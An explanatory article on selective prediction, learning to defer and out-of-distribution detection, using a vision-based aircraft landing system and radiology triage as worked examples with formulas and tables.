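# Learning to defer and selective prediction: when a model should hand over to a human

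## What does it mean for a model to hand a decision to a human?

Most machine-learning models return an answer for every input, even when the answer is likely to be wrong. Selective prediction and learning to defer are two ways to deal with this. In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. In learning to defer, engineers train a model on records of a person's decisions so that it learns which cases that person should decide. Both are useful to hospitals, payment companies and online platforms, which have more cases than their experts can review. They are also useful in aviation, but there the aircraft keeps moving while control passes from the model to the pilot.

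Selective prediction is older than learning to defer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, traces it to 1970, when Chow studied how a classifier should trade errors against refusals to answer. The survey describes a selective prediction system as a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which decides for each input whether the system returns the answer or an empty symbol.

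Learning to defer keeps the rejector, which now chooses between the model and a human. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* because somebody often still has to decide after a model refuses. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. The model's uncertainty is a reason to pass those cases to a doctor, unless the doctor is even worse at them, in which case the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

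### Abstaining, deferring, warning and requesting takeover

An alert on a screen can be part of quite different arrangements between a model and a person. Asking who acts next, and what happens if nobody does, helps tell them apart.

A model abstains when it withholds an answer and the design doesn't specify who will answer instead. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) distinguishes selective classification from learning to defer on this basis, since selective classification assumes no downstream expert. Designers judge an abstaining model by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it decides itself, and by its errors on those inputs, without counting errors on the rest.

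Aviation already has a clear case of abstention. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image, and added a check on its output. The check finds the aircraft position that best fits the corners, projects the known runway back into the image from that position, and measures the mismatch. In one example, the network put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No real position of the aircraft could produce such a picture, so the mismatch was large and the check rejected the output. The design does not cover what steers the aircraft after a rejection.

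A model defers when it passes a case to a particular person or team, whose decision then stands. Abstention requires only an estimate of the model's own weaknesses, but deferral also requires an estimate of the human's. If the human does not respond, the case stays undecided.

When a system only warns a person that something may be wrong, the model stays in charge, and nothing changes if the person misses the warning. Safety engineers also pay close attention to failures that produce no warning. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes fault trees for lost guidance and for erroneous guidance during landing, both without any indication from the system.

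Requesting takeover concerns continuous control, such as steering, which cannot be left waiting for a human as a case can. Until the pilot responds, something must still fly the aircraft, probably the same system that just reported trouble. If the pilot never responds, the system has to continue beyond its competence, fall back on a simpler manoeuvre, or disengage.

A pilot can also take control without a takeover request, in which case the pilot, rather than the system, has to detect the problem. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The paper takes two scenarios from the automation levels of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), one in which a human can override the autopilot and one with no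 human.

Strictly, a handover is a transfer of a decision or of continuous control from the model to the human. Of these acts, only deferral and takeover meet that definition. An abstention becomes a handover if someone takes on the unanswered case.

### An aircraft on approach and a queue of X-rays

The following example and its numbers are invented, although engineers have built and tested similar components. A light aircraft with one pilot aboard descends towards a runway at 70 knots on a standard three-degree slope. A neural network locates the runway in images from a forward camera. Software uses the runway's location to compute the aircraft's position, and an autopilot flies the approach. A monitor scores how far each output can be trusted. When the score falls too low, the system can hand control back to the pilot.

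The real counterpart is the visual landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the FAA. Balduzzi and colleagues report on eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida in March 2021, and consider using the system for both pilot assistance and full autonomy. They judge that it performed well and that they understood its failures, but this is the developer's own judgment, based on a small number of landings. According to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), the technique is attractive because a camera-based position estimate needs none of the ground equipment behind the instrument landing system and does not rely directly on satellite navigation. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes how other groups have gone from finding the runway to guiding and controlling the aircraft in simulation.

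All four acts can occur in this cockpit. The monitor abstains if it discards a single bad image while the autopilot continues on its other sensors, which requires nothing from the pilot. The system warns the pilot if it reports that guidance has degraded but keeps the autopilot engaged. It defers if it leaves the pilot to choose between continuing and breaking off the landing. It requests a takeover if it signals that the autopilot is about to disengage.

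A hospital model that sorts chest X-rays, one of Mozannar and Sontag's motivating cases, reports on the films it is likely to get right and sends the others to a radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads these in turn. The films don't change while they wait, and, short of an emergency, another twenty minutes on the list does no harm.

### The always-ready human

Most of the mathematics of deferral describes the radiologist much better than the pilot. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when every error costs the same, the best possible rejector hands a case over whenever

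P(M = Y | X = x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X = x).

Here x is the input, Y the true answer and M the human's answer. The left side is the chance that the human is right on an input like this one, and the right side is the chance that the best answer anyone could derive from the input alone is right. Training a model to approximate this comparison requires a special loss function. The formula assumes that the human's chance of being right depends only on x. It has no term for the time of day, what the person was doing a moment ago, or how soon they must answer.

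The formula treats the human as immediately available, undisturbed by other work, and exactly as accurate as in the training data. Madras and colleagues similarly model the decision-maker as a fixed and unknown function. They allow that the person may have information the model lacks, such as the result of an extra medical test. This allowance only adds to what the human knows, but a pilot who has not followed the last minute of the approach may have less information than the autopilot.

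The early experiments could hardly have exposed the problem, because none of their experts could be busy. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated theirs, and Mozannar and Sontag used a mixture of synthetic experts and experts based on recorded human labels. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues write that most methods still treat experts as "static oracles with constant performance". They are promoting an alternative, but the formula above supports their criticism.

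For the X-ray queue, the assumption is only a fair approximation. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to about 28 per hundred cancer-free cases.

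A person can handle only a limited number of cases in a given period, called their deferral capacity, so queues fill up. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of fraud detection, where analysts may review only about 5% of purchases and are sometimes unavailable. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a penalty for every case that waits instead of assuming that the expert answers at once, but they still assume that the expert is always correct.

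The approximation often fails outright in the cockpit. At 70 knots the aircraft covers 36 metres every second, so the scene the network could not handle has already changed by the time the pilot looks up. The pilot may be talking to a controller or searching for other traffic. The alert may also startle the pilot and disrupt the performance that the rule depends on.

The pilot may also have no help. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) places landing among the most complex and risk-prone phases of flight, and lists two-pilot crews among the safeguards that now support it. It also describes an industry moving towards single-pilot operations, in which the person who receives the handover would be the only one aboard who can fly. In the extreme case, the pilot is incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005, and cannot take over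 however much notice the system gives. Paul and colleagues give incapacitation as a reason an aircraft might need to land itself.

The pilot may still be the better judge. During the second Florida flight, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the scene from the cockpit, so a pilot might well have had a better view of the runway. Seeing the runway better is different from being prepared to fly the next ten seconds, but the formula combines both into a single probability.

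### Readiness, time budget and context

Four terms distinguish things that the formula treats as one. One of them, readiness, is how well a person can take over at a particular moment, given their attention, workload and knowledge of the situation.

The time budget is the time between a handover request and the moment by which the human must be in control, and it depends on the situation. Takeover time is how long a particular person needs after the request to resume control. The handover can succeed only if the takeover time fits within the time budget. In the approach illustration, the aircraft descends at about 370 feet a minute. If the pilot must be in control by 100 feet above the ground, a request at 500 feet leaves about 65 seconds, and a request at 200 feet leaves about 16.

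Context at handover is what the person knows when the request arrives, such as the aircraft's position and speed, what the autopilot was doing, and why it is handing over control. Context is part of readiness, but it is worth naming separately because a designer can supply some of it. A display can show why the monitor rejected the runway position, for example, but it cannot reduce the pilot's workload.

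Suppose, again with invented figures, that haze has cut the network's chance of completing the approach safely to 80%. A pilot who has been following the approach would succeed 95% of the time, and a pilot who has not would succeed 50% of the time. The pilot is following on 60% of occasions. A rule trained on attentive pilots would always hand over, because 95% is higher than 80%. The true success rate would then be 77%, which is lower than the 80% achieved by never handing over.

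If the engineers had collected their data from real handovers, the rule would use the correct average of 77%, never hand over, and achieve 80%. A rule that could tell which pilot it had would hand over only to the attentive one and achieve 89%. The extra nine points come entirely from information about the pilot, which more pictures of runways would not provide.

The mathematics allows a term for the human's state at handover. Mou and colleagues let the human's accuracy change with time, and remark that a description of the expert's current state could be used instead of time. The central question is therefore empirical. Does the deferral rule represent the person's readiness, the time budget or the context at handover, and if so, has anyone measured these on real people?

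## How does a model use its own confidence to decide when to abstain?

The simplest rejector abstains when the model's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold, and most classifiers already produce a number that can serve as confidence. A neural network classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers commonly use the largest as the confidence. They then have to choose the threshold and check whether confident answers are more often right.

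### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that knows the true probability of each class. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the system answers an input x with class k, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(Y = k | X = x), and this is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, with an expected cost of

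1 − max over y of P(Y = y | X = x).

Abstaining costs c whatever the input. It is the cheaper choice when c is below that expression, so the system should abstain whenever

max over y of P(Y = y | X = x) < 1 − c.

Suppose a classifier labels camera images of a runway "clear" or "blocked", and the penalty is 1 for an error and c = 0.1 for abstaining, so ten abstentions are as bad as one error. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1 − c = 0.9. If an image has a 0.95 probability of showing a clear runway, the expected penalty for answering is 0.05, so the classifier answers. At 0.85, the expected penalty is 0.15, so it abstains. With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so the classifier never abstains if c is above 0.5.

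Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the reject rate changes with the confidence threshold. When the threshold drops slightly, the newly accepted inputs have a probability of error of about one minus the threshold. Adding up the expected errors as the threshold falls from its maximum to the chosen value gives the total error rate without any labelled data. Both results depend on correct probabilities, and a trained network only estimates them.

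The penalty for abstaining is also hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of choosing penalties for disengaging an autopilot driving system. A designer can avoid specifying a penalty by fixing the highest acceptable error rate and answering as many inputs as possible, or by fixing the share of inputs to answer and making as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule. The system answers when the expected loss on an input is below a threshold and abstains when it is above, choosing at random if necessary when the two are equal. In Chow's version, the threshold equals the penalty for abstaining. A designer who requires the system to answer 95% of inputs therefore also sets a penalty implicitly.

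### Building a risk–coverage curve

Since the probabilities are only estimates, engineers test the rejector on labelled data. Geifman and El-Yaniv write the system as a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. With ℓ for the loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the two standard measures are

coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

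Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs the model decides itself. Suppose the runway classifier has made ten predictions, listed here from most to least confident. As the threshold is lowered, the classifier accepts them one at a time from the top, and each row gives the coverage and selective risk at that point.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0.000 |
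| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0.000 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0/3 = 0.000 |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 0.83 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 0.76 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 0.62 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 0.333 |
| 0.55 | right | 100% | 3/10 = 0.300 |

Plotting the last column against the third gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.179, and lower is better. If the three errors had been the three least confident predictions, the area would have been 0.065. If confidence had been unrelated to correctness, the area would have averaged 0.3, the overall error rate.

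### What the area rewards

A model has a low area under the risk-coverage curve if it makes few errors and ranks those errors near the bottom by confidence. According to Franc and colleagues, the area is the performance to expect if somebody picked the target coverage at random, with every value equally likely. A real operator would not pick it that way. An airline whose landing aid answers 95% of the time has little interest in how the aid would perform at 20% coverage.

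Errors also count for much more when the model is more confident. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrote the area as a weighted average of losses. Each input x has the weight −ln(1 − G(x)), where G(x) is the share of inputs on which the model is no more confident than on x. The weight grows without limit as G(x) approaches 1. Among ten predictions ranked by confidence, an error on the most confident has a weight of 2.93 and an error on the least confident has a weight of 0.1. Moving one error in the table from fourth place to first would roughly double the area, from 0.179 to 0.362, although the model would still have made three errors in ten.

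Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the area fails basic requirements for comparing systems, and proposes a replacement, AUGRC. AUGRC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones, so it measures how often the model accepts an input and gets it wrong. In the example, AUGRC is 0.13, and moving the error to first place raises it only to 0.16. The paper also suggests computing the area over only the coverage range that matters to an application, which would suit the airline.

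Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order of the most confident predictions, which receive the largest weights, usually means little. The heavy weights have some merit for a landing system, though, because no usable threshold will stop an error made with the highest confidence.

A test set gives only an estimate of the area that the model would have on unlimited data. Zhou, Van Landeghem and their co-authors proved that the usual estimate is slightly biased but converges, with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n) for n test examples. That quantity falls to about a seventh when n grows from 100 to 10,000. They also tested a simpler formula that Franc and colleagues had proposed because it is easy to train on. It underestimated the area, and doubling it, as Franc and colleagues had suggested, usually gave an overestimate.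 As a training target, the simpler formula did about as well as the better estimate. Training with either one reduced one image classifier's area from 0.0497 to 0.0447.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To estimate it, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. In the runway example, the four predictions above 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.958 and an accuracy of 0.75. The other six have an average confidence of 0.723 and an accuracy of 0.667. The weighted average of the two gaps gives an estimated error of 0.117. Binning can only underestimate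 the true error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct miscalibrated confidences. Engineers divide the network's raw scores by a constant T before the softmax, and choose T on held-out data so that the confidences fit the outcomes better. A T above 1 moves every confidence towards an even split between the classes. With T = 2, the average of the ten confidences in the example drops from 0.82 to 0.71, close to the accuracy of 0.70. The highest confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.91, and the confidence of the confident error drops from 0.92 to 0.77.

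The order of the predictions stays the same, so the curve and its area do too, although temperature scaling can change the order somewhat when there are more than two classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this point when they applied softmax confidence to deep networks. They acknowledged doubts about whether softmax outputs are probabilities, but a rejector that tunes its threshold on data needs only a ranking.

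Chow's rule, however, needs probabilities because it sets its threshold from c, the penalty for abstaining. With c = 0.1 and the original confidences, it accepts the first four predictions in the table. One of these is wrong, so the total penalty is 1 for the error plus 0.6 for six abstentions, or 1.6. Abstaining on all ten would have given a total of only 1. After temperature scaling, the rule accepts only the first prediction and the total falls to 0.9.

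Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.7 on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to answer questions that require several pieces of evidence and to state a confidence with each answer. They rewarded one version only for correct answers, and also penalized a second when its confidence didn't match the result. They derived a third version's reward from the area under the risk–coverage curve.

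The second version was by far the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.05 against 0.24 for the third. But the third ranked its answers better. On the 10% of questions where each model was most confident, the third was right 66.0% of the time, the second 53.5% and the first 45.5%. The first version was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its confidence averaged 1.00 on questions that all three versions got right and 0.98 on questions that all three got wrong, while the third averaged 0.89 and 0.52. The researchers were testing their own method, but the separation is large, and the method also gave the lowest area on question sets from outside its training data.

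Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative to softmax confidence. Engineers run the same input through the network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and treat disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that the two methods performed almost equally well on small images. Softmax did better on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the model answered 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout.

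Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) got a different result in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, where they classified sentences in several languages as simple or complex. Softmax worked well on text like the training data but was less reliable on other text, where dropout worked better. Abstaining on the 10% most uncertain sentences modestly raised macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, from 0.81 to 0.85.

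A score can also measure the wrong uncertainty. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studied software that identifies molecules by first predicting their chemical features and then ranking candidate molecules against the prediction. Uncertainty about the features was a poor guide to whether the top candidate was correct, but uncertainty about the ranking was a good one. The visual landing system in the first section also works in two stages, so a rejector that uses only uncertainty about the runway's corners may miss the error that matters to the pilot, the one in the computed position.

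### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A simple way to meet a target error rate is to try several confidence thresholds on held-out data and keep one that works. Luo and colleagues did this on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy. The threshold chosen for the well-calibrated version of their model gave 81.0% accuracy on the validation questions and 72.2% on the test questions. The model answered so few questions that these percentages correspond to about 17 right out of 21 and 13 out of 18, so one more correct answer among the 18 would have met the target on the test set. The version trained on ranking reached 78.9% on both sets, but it answered only about 38 questions in each and left the other 97% unanswered.

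Selection with guaranteed risk, an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv, accounts for this kind of luck. The designer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled examples not used in training, a target risk r*, and a small allowed probability δ of exceeding that risk.

1. Sort the examples by confidence, and set the threshold at the confidence of the middle one.
2. Count the examples at or above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
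3. Compute a pessimistic bound b on the true selective risk, as explained below.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat with the middle of the remaining range, for k steps in all, where k is log₂ m rounded up. Return the last threshold and its bound.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ from j = 0 to e of C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k,

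where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer in n answers if the true error rate were b. The algorithm thus finds an error rate so high that a result this good would have been very unlikely. It divides δ by k because it computes k bounds, and each of them could fail. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold, including the one for the threshold it returns.

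Small samples give very weak guarantees. In the runway example, the three most confident predictions were all correct. With δ = 0.05 and four steps, the equation becomes (1 − b)³ = 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the bound on the error rate is 77%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.001. Their network was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. For a target risk of 1%, the algorithm returned a bound of 0.99%. On fresh images, the classifier answered 78.6% of the time and was wrong on 0.92% of its answers. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% of the time and was wrong on 4.86% of its answers.

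With those settings, certifying a 1% error rate takes at least 943 accepted examples, even if the model gets every one right. Certifying a rate of one error in a million would take about ten million examples. Few developers could collect that many labelled landings, so this method alone is unlikely to certify the very low failure rates people expect of aircraft.

The guarantee also requires the labelled examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the future inputs. Jürgens and colleagues, who apply the algorithm to molecules, state the condition as exchangeability, which means that shuffling old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. Flight data can easily violate this condition. A thousand consecutive frames from one approach show nearly the same scene, so they carry far less information than frames from a thousand separate approaches. A sample from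 clear days in Florida can't support a guarantee for fog in Zurich. Out-of-distribution scores are used to detect such changes.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted inputs. A landing system could meet a 1% error target overall and still be wrong on a third of the hazy images it accepts, if haze is rare. A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate the bound, but it can leave the bound far above the target.

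### One price for every handover

Chow's rule, the curve and the guarantee don't cover what happens after the model abstains, and some researchers assign it no penalty. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy varied little between models, while abstaining on low-confidence cases substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage. Their scoring penalizes wrongly supporting a claim more than wrongly refuting one, and doesn't penalize abstaining. In Chow's formula, a penalty of zero for abstaining puts the threshold at 1, so the system would answer only when certain. The researchers avoid this by varying the threshold and reporting the whole curve.

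Abstaining may do little harm when a scientist can just read more papers. But in Geifman and El-Yaniv's motivating example, a driving network disengages and alerts a human driver, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". Nothing in their mathematics represents whether the driver is awake. Chow's rule includes a penalty c for abstaining, but c is constant, so the penalty is the same whoever receives the handover and whenever it comes.

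For the hypothetical pilot in the first section, the handover penalty c could be the chance that the pilot then fails. If so, c is 0.05 when the pilot has been following the approach and 0.5 otherwise, and Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Using an average penalty of 0.23 sets the threshold at 0.77 in both cases. A constant c also ignores the time budget, so a handover request at 200 feet carries the same penalty as one at 500 feet.

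## Can a model tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A classifier can be confident and wrong about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution and try to detect it with an out-of-distribution score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. The guarantees in the previous section hold only while new inputs resemble the old ones, so a landing system needs a way to detect when they no longer do.

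The overconfidence comes partly from the softmax, which has no option for "none of these". The runway classifier from the previous section must label a picture of a hangar wall either "clear" or "blocked". Softmax confidence also depends only on the gaps between raw scores. Suppose a normal image gets a raw score of 10 for "clear" and 5 for "blocked", while an image taken through an iced-up lens gets 3 and −2. Both gaps are 5, so both images get a confidence of 0.993.

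Training determines the boundary between classes only where there are examples. The boundary extends beyond those regions, and the model can assign very high confidence to an input far from the boundary even if no training example was near that input.

### Four out-of-distribution scores

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a network's maximum softmax probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar and misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones, and proposed it as a baseline for detecting both. They also found that networks rarely spread their probability evenly over the classes when the input is unfamiliar. *SABRE* (2026), a study of how to choose between detectors, traces three later scores to Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance, 2018), Liu and colleagues (energy, 2020), and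 Sun and colleagues (nearest-neighbour distance, 2022). All four scores work on an already trained network.

In the formulas below, f_k(x) is the raw score for class k, and h(x) is the feature vector, a list of numbers that the network computes before the raw scores. A higher result from any of the formulas means a less familiar input.

Maximum softmax: 1 − max over k of [exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))]

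Energy: −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

Mahalanobis: min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Nearest neighbour: the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data

Energy uses the size of the raw scores as well as the gaps between them. With the constant T set to 1, the normal runway image has an energy of −10.0 and the image from the iced-up lens has −3.0, so energy can separate two images that softmax confidence cannot. This works only if unfamiliar inputs produce low raw scores, and ordinary training does not ensure that they do.

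The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class average μ_c, adjusted by the covariance matrix C for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 10, a departure of 5 counts as 25 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The score assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't make that assumption, but the system has to store and search the training features.

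### How well the scores work now

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 scores for detecting unfamiliar images on 655 difficult photographs from ImageNet itself. Annotators had filed each photograph under one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although it shows something else. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labelled "electric ray". The researchers set each score's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, then counted the unfamiliar images it missed. Flagging 5% of images at random would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

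| Unfamiliar images missed | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Best of all 21 scores | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The columns are three image networks, and ResNet50 is the oldest and smallest. On ResNet50, the 2016 baseline beat the three scores that came after it. On DINOv3-7B, the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance. A variant of it gave the best result in the table by rescaling the feature vectors to equal length and correcting for distance from the training data as a whole. With 655 images, each figure has a margin of error of up to 3.9 percentage points, so some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. The bottom row also overstates performance, because the researchers could identify the best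 score only after seeing the results.

The scores do much better on images that are plainly different. With EVA02-L and the best score for each collection, the share missed was 1.2% for a set of plant photographs, 5.8% for OpenImage-O, a general collection, and 16.9% for NINCO, whose makers had checked that it contained no familiar classes. A landing system could face both plainly different inputs, such as an image from a camera covered in ice, and inputs more like the fish, such as a taxiway beside the runway.

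Researchers often summarize a score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. The best AUROC for EVA02-L on the difficult photographs was 84.2%, but the score that achieved it missed 65% of those photographs at the 5% false-alarm rate.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images to words. One of these, SigLIP2-g, missed 51.3% of the photographs when the researchers gave it a machine-written list of things that resemble the known classes, and 6.0% when they gave it the correct names. Detection was therefore good when somebody already knew which unfamiliar things would appear, but nobody knows this when a model is in operation.

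No score is a safe default, either. None was best on every dataset in OpenOOD, a standard set of tests, according to *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025).

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A good detector of unfamiliar inputs may be a poor detector of errors, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Suppose the runway classifier gives an image raw scores of 10 for "clear" and 10 for "blocked". Softmax confidence is 0.5, which correctly shows that the answer is a guess. But the energy is −10.7, which makes the image look even more familiar than the normal one.

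Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, compared methods on both tasks. They trained two networks to classify CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. One was trained normally and the other with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar but worse at ranking its own errors on ordinary pictures, as measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve.

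One recommendation is to use two scores with separate thresholds, and to accept an answer only if the input looks familiar and the confidence is high. Adding an out-of-distribution score to softmax confidence helped a lot when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar. The evaluation measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so adding the second score can never make the measured result worse. It can make the result worse when a designer has to fix both thresholds beforehand.

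*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that, for medical images, methods known to improve out-of-distribution detection did not reliably improve error detection on familiar inputs.

### A monitor for runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on landing images. They trained a small network to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a box where there was no runway, or placed the box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

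Three run-time monitors, which check the system while it operates, decided whether to reject each image or its result:

1. A position monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work. These included a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees.
2. An appearance monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected any image with a value in the extreme tails of the training data, such as the outer 1%.
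3. An internal monitor compared values from inside the network with those recorded during correct detections in training. The researchers had grouped the recorded values into clusters and drawn a box around each, and the monitor rejected a detection that fell outside every box.

Dario and colleagues report results as shares of all images. Converting them into error rates gives the following table.

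| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Appearance | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Since the model made errors on 20.2% of the images, rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column. The position and appearance monitors did hardly better than that. The monitors do catch different errors, as the researchers emphasize, but using all three meant rejecting 39% of the correct results to catch 48% of the errors. The researchers acknowledge that this is not good enough for safety-critical use.

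The researchers then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. In the thickest fog, the network was still right on 71% of the images. The appearance monitor caught 96% of the errors, but it also rejected 94% of the correct results. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The internal monitor caught only 6% of those errors, probably because the noise had disrupted the values it relied on, while the appearance monitor rejected every image.

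### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues came close to this performance on OpenImage-O, one of the easier collections. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar frames. The share of alarms that are real is

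95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

A camera makes the problem worse because it produces many frames a second. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), a network that steers a taxiing aircraft ran at 33 frames a second, or 25 with an anomaly detector added. At 25 frames a second, the last three minutes of the approach in the first section would contain 4,500 frames. The detector would raise about four real alarms and 225 false ones, or one false alarm every 0.8 seconds on average.

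An alarm raises the probability that a frame is unfamiliar from 0.1% to 1.9%. Despite this large increase, the pilot has little reason to disconnect an autopilot close to the ground, especially as the network may be right even about an unfamiliar frame. A pilot who took over at every alarm would do so needlessly 98 times in 100, and one who learned to ignore the alarms would miss the real ones. If only 0.1% of familiar frames triggered an alarm, about half of the alarms would be real, but there would still be four or five false ones per approach.

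This calculation treats each frame as a separate event. But consecutive frames look alike, so both real and false alarms would tend to come in bursts. A system can wait for several failed checks in a row before it acts, as the run-time guard in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does.

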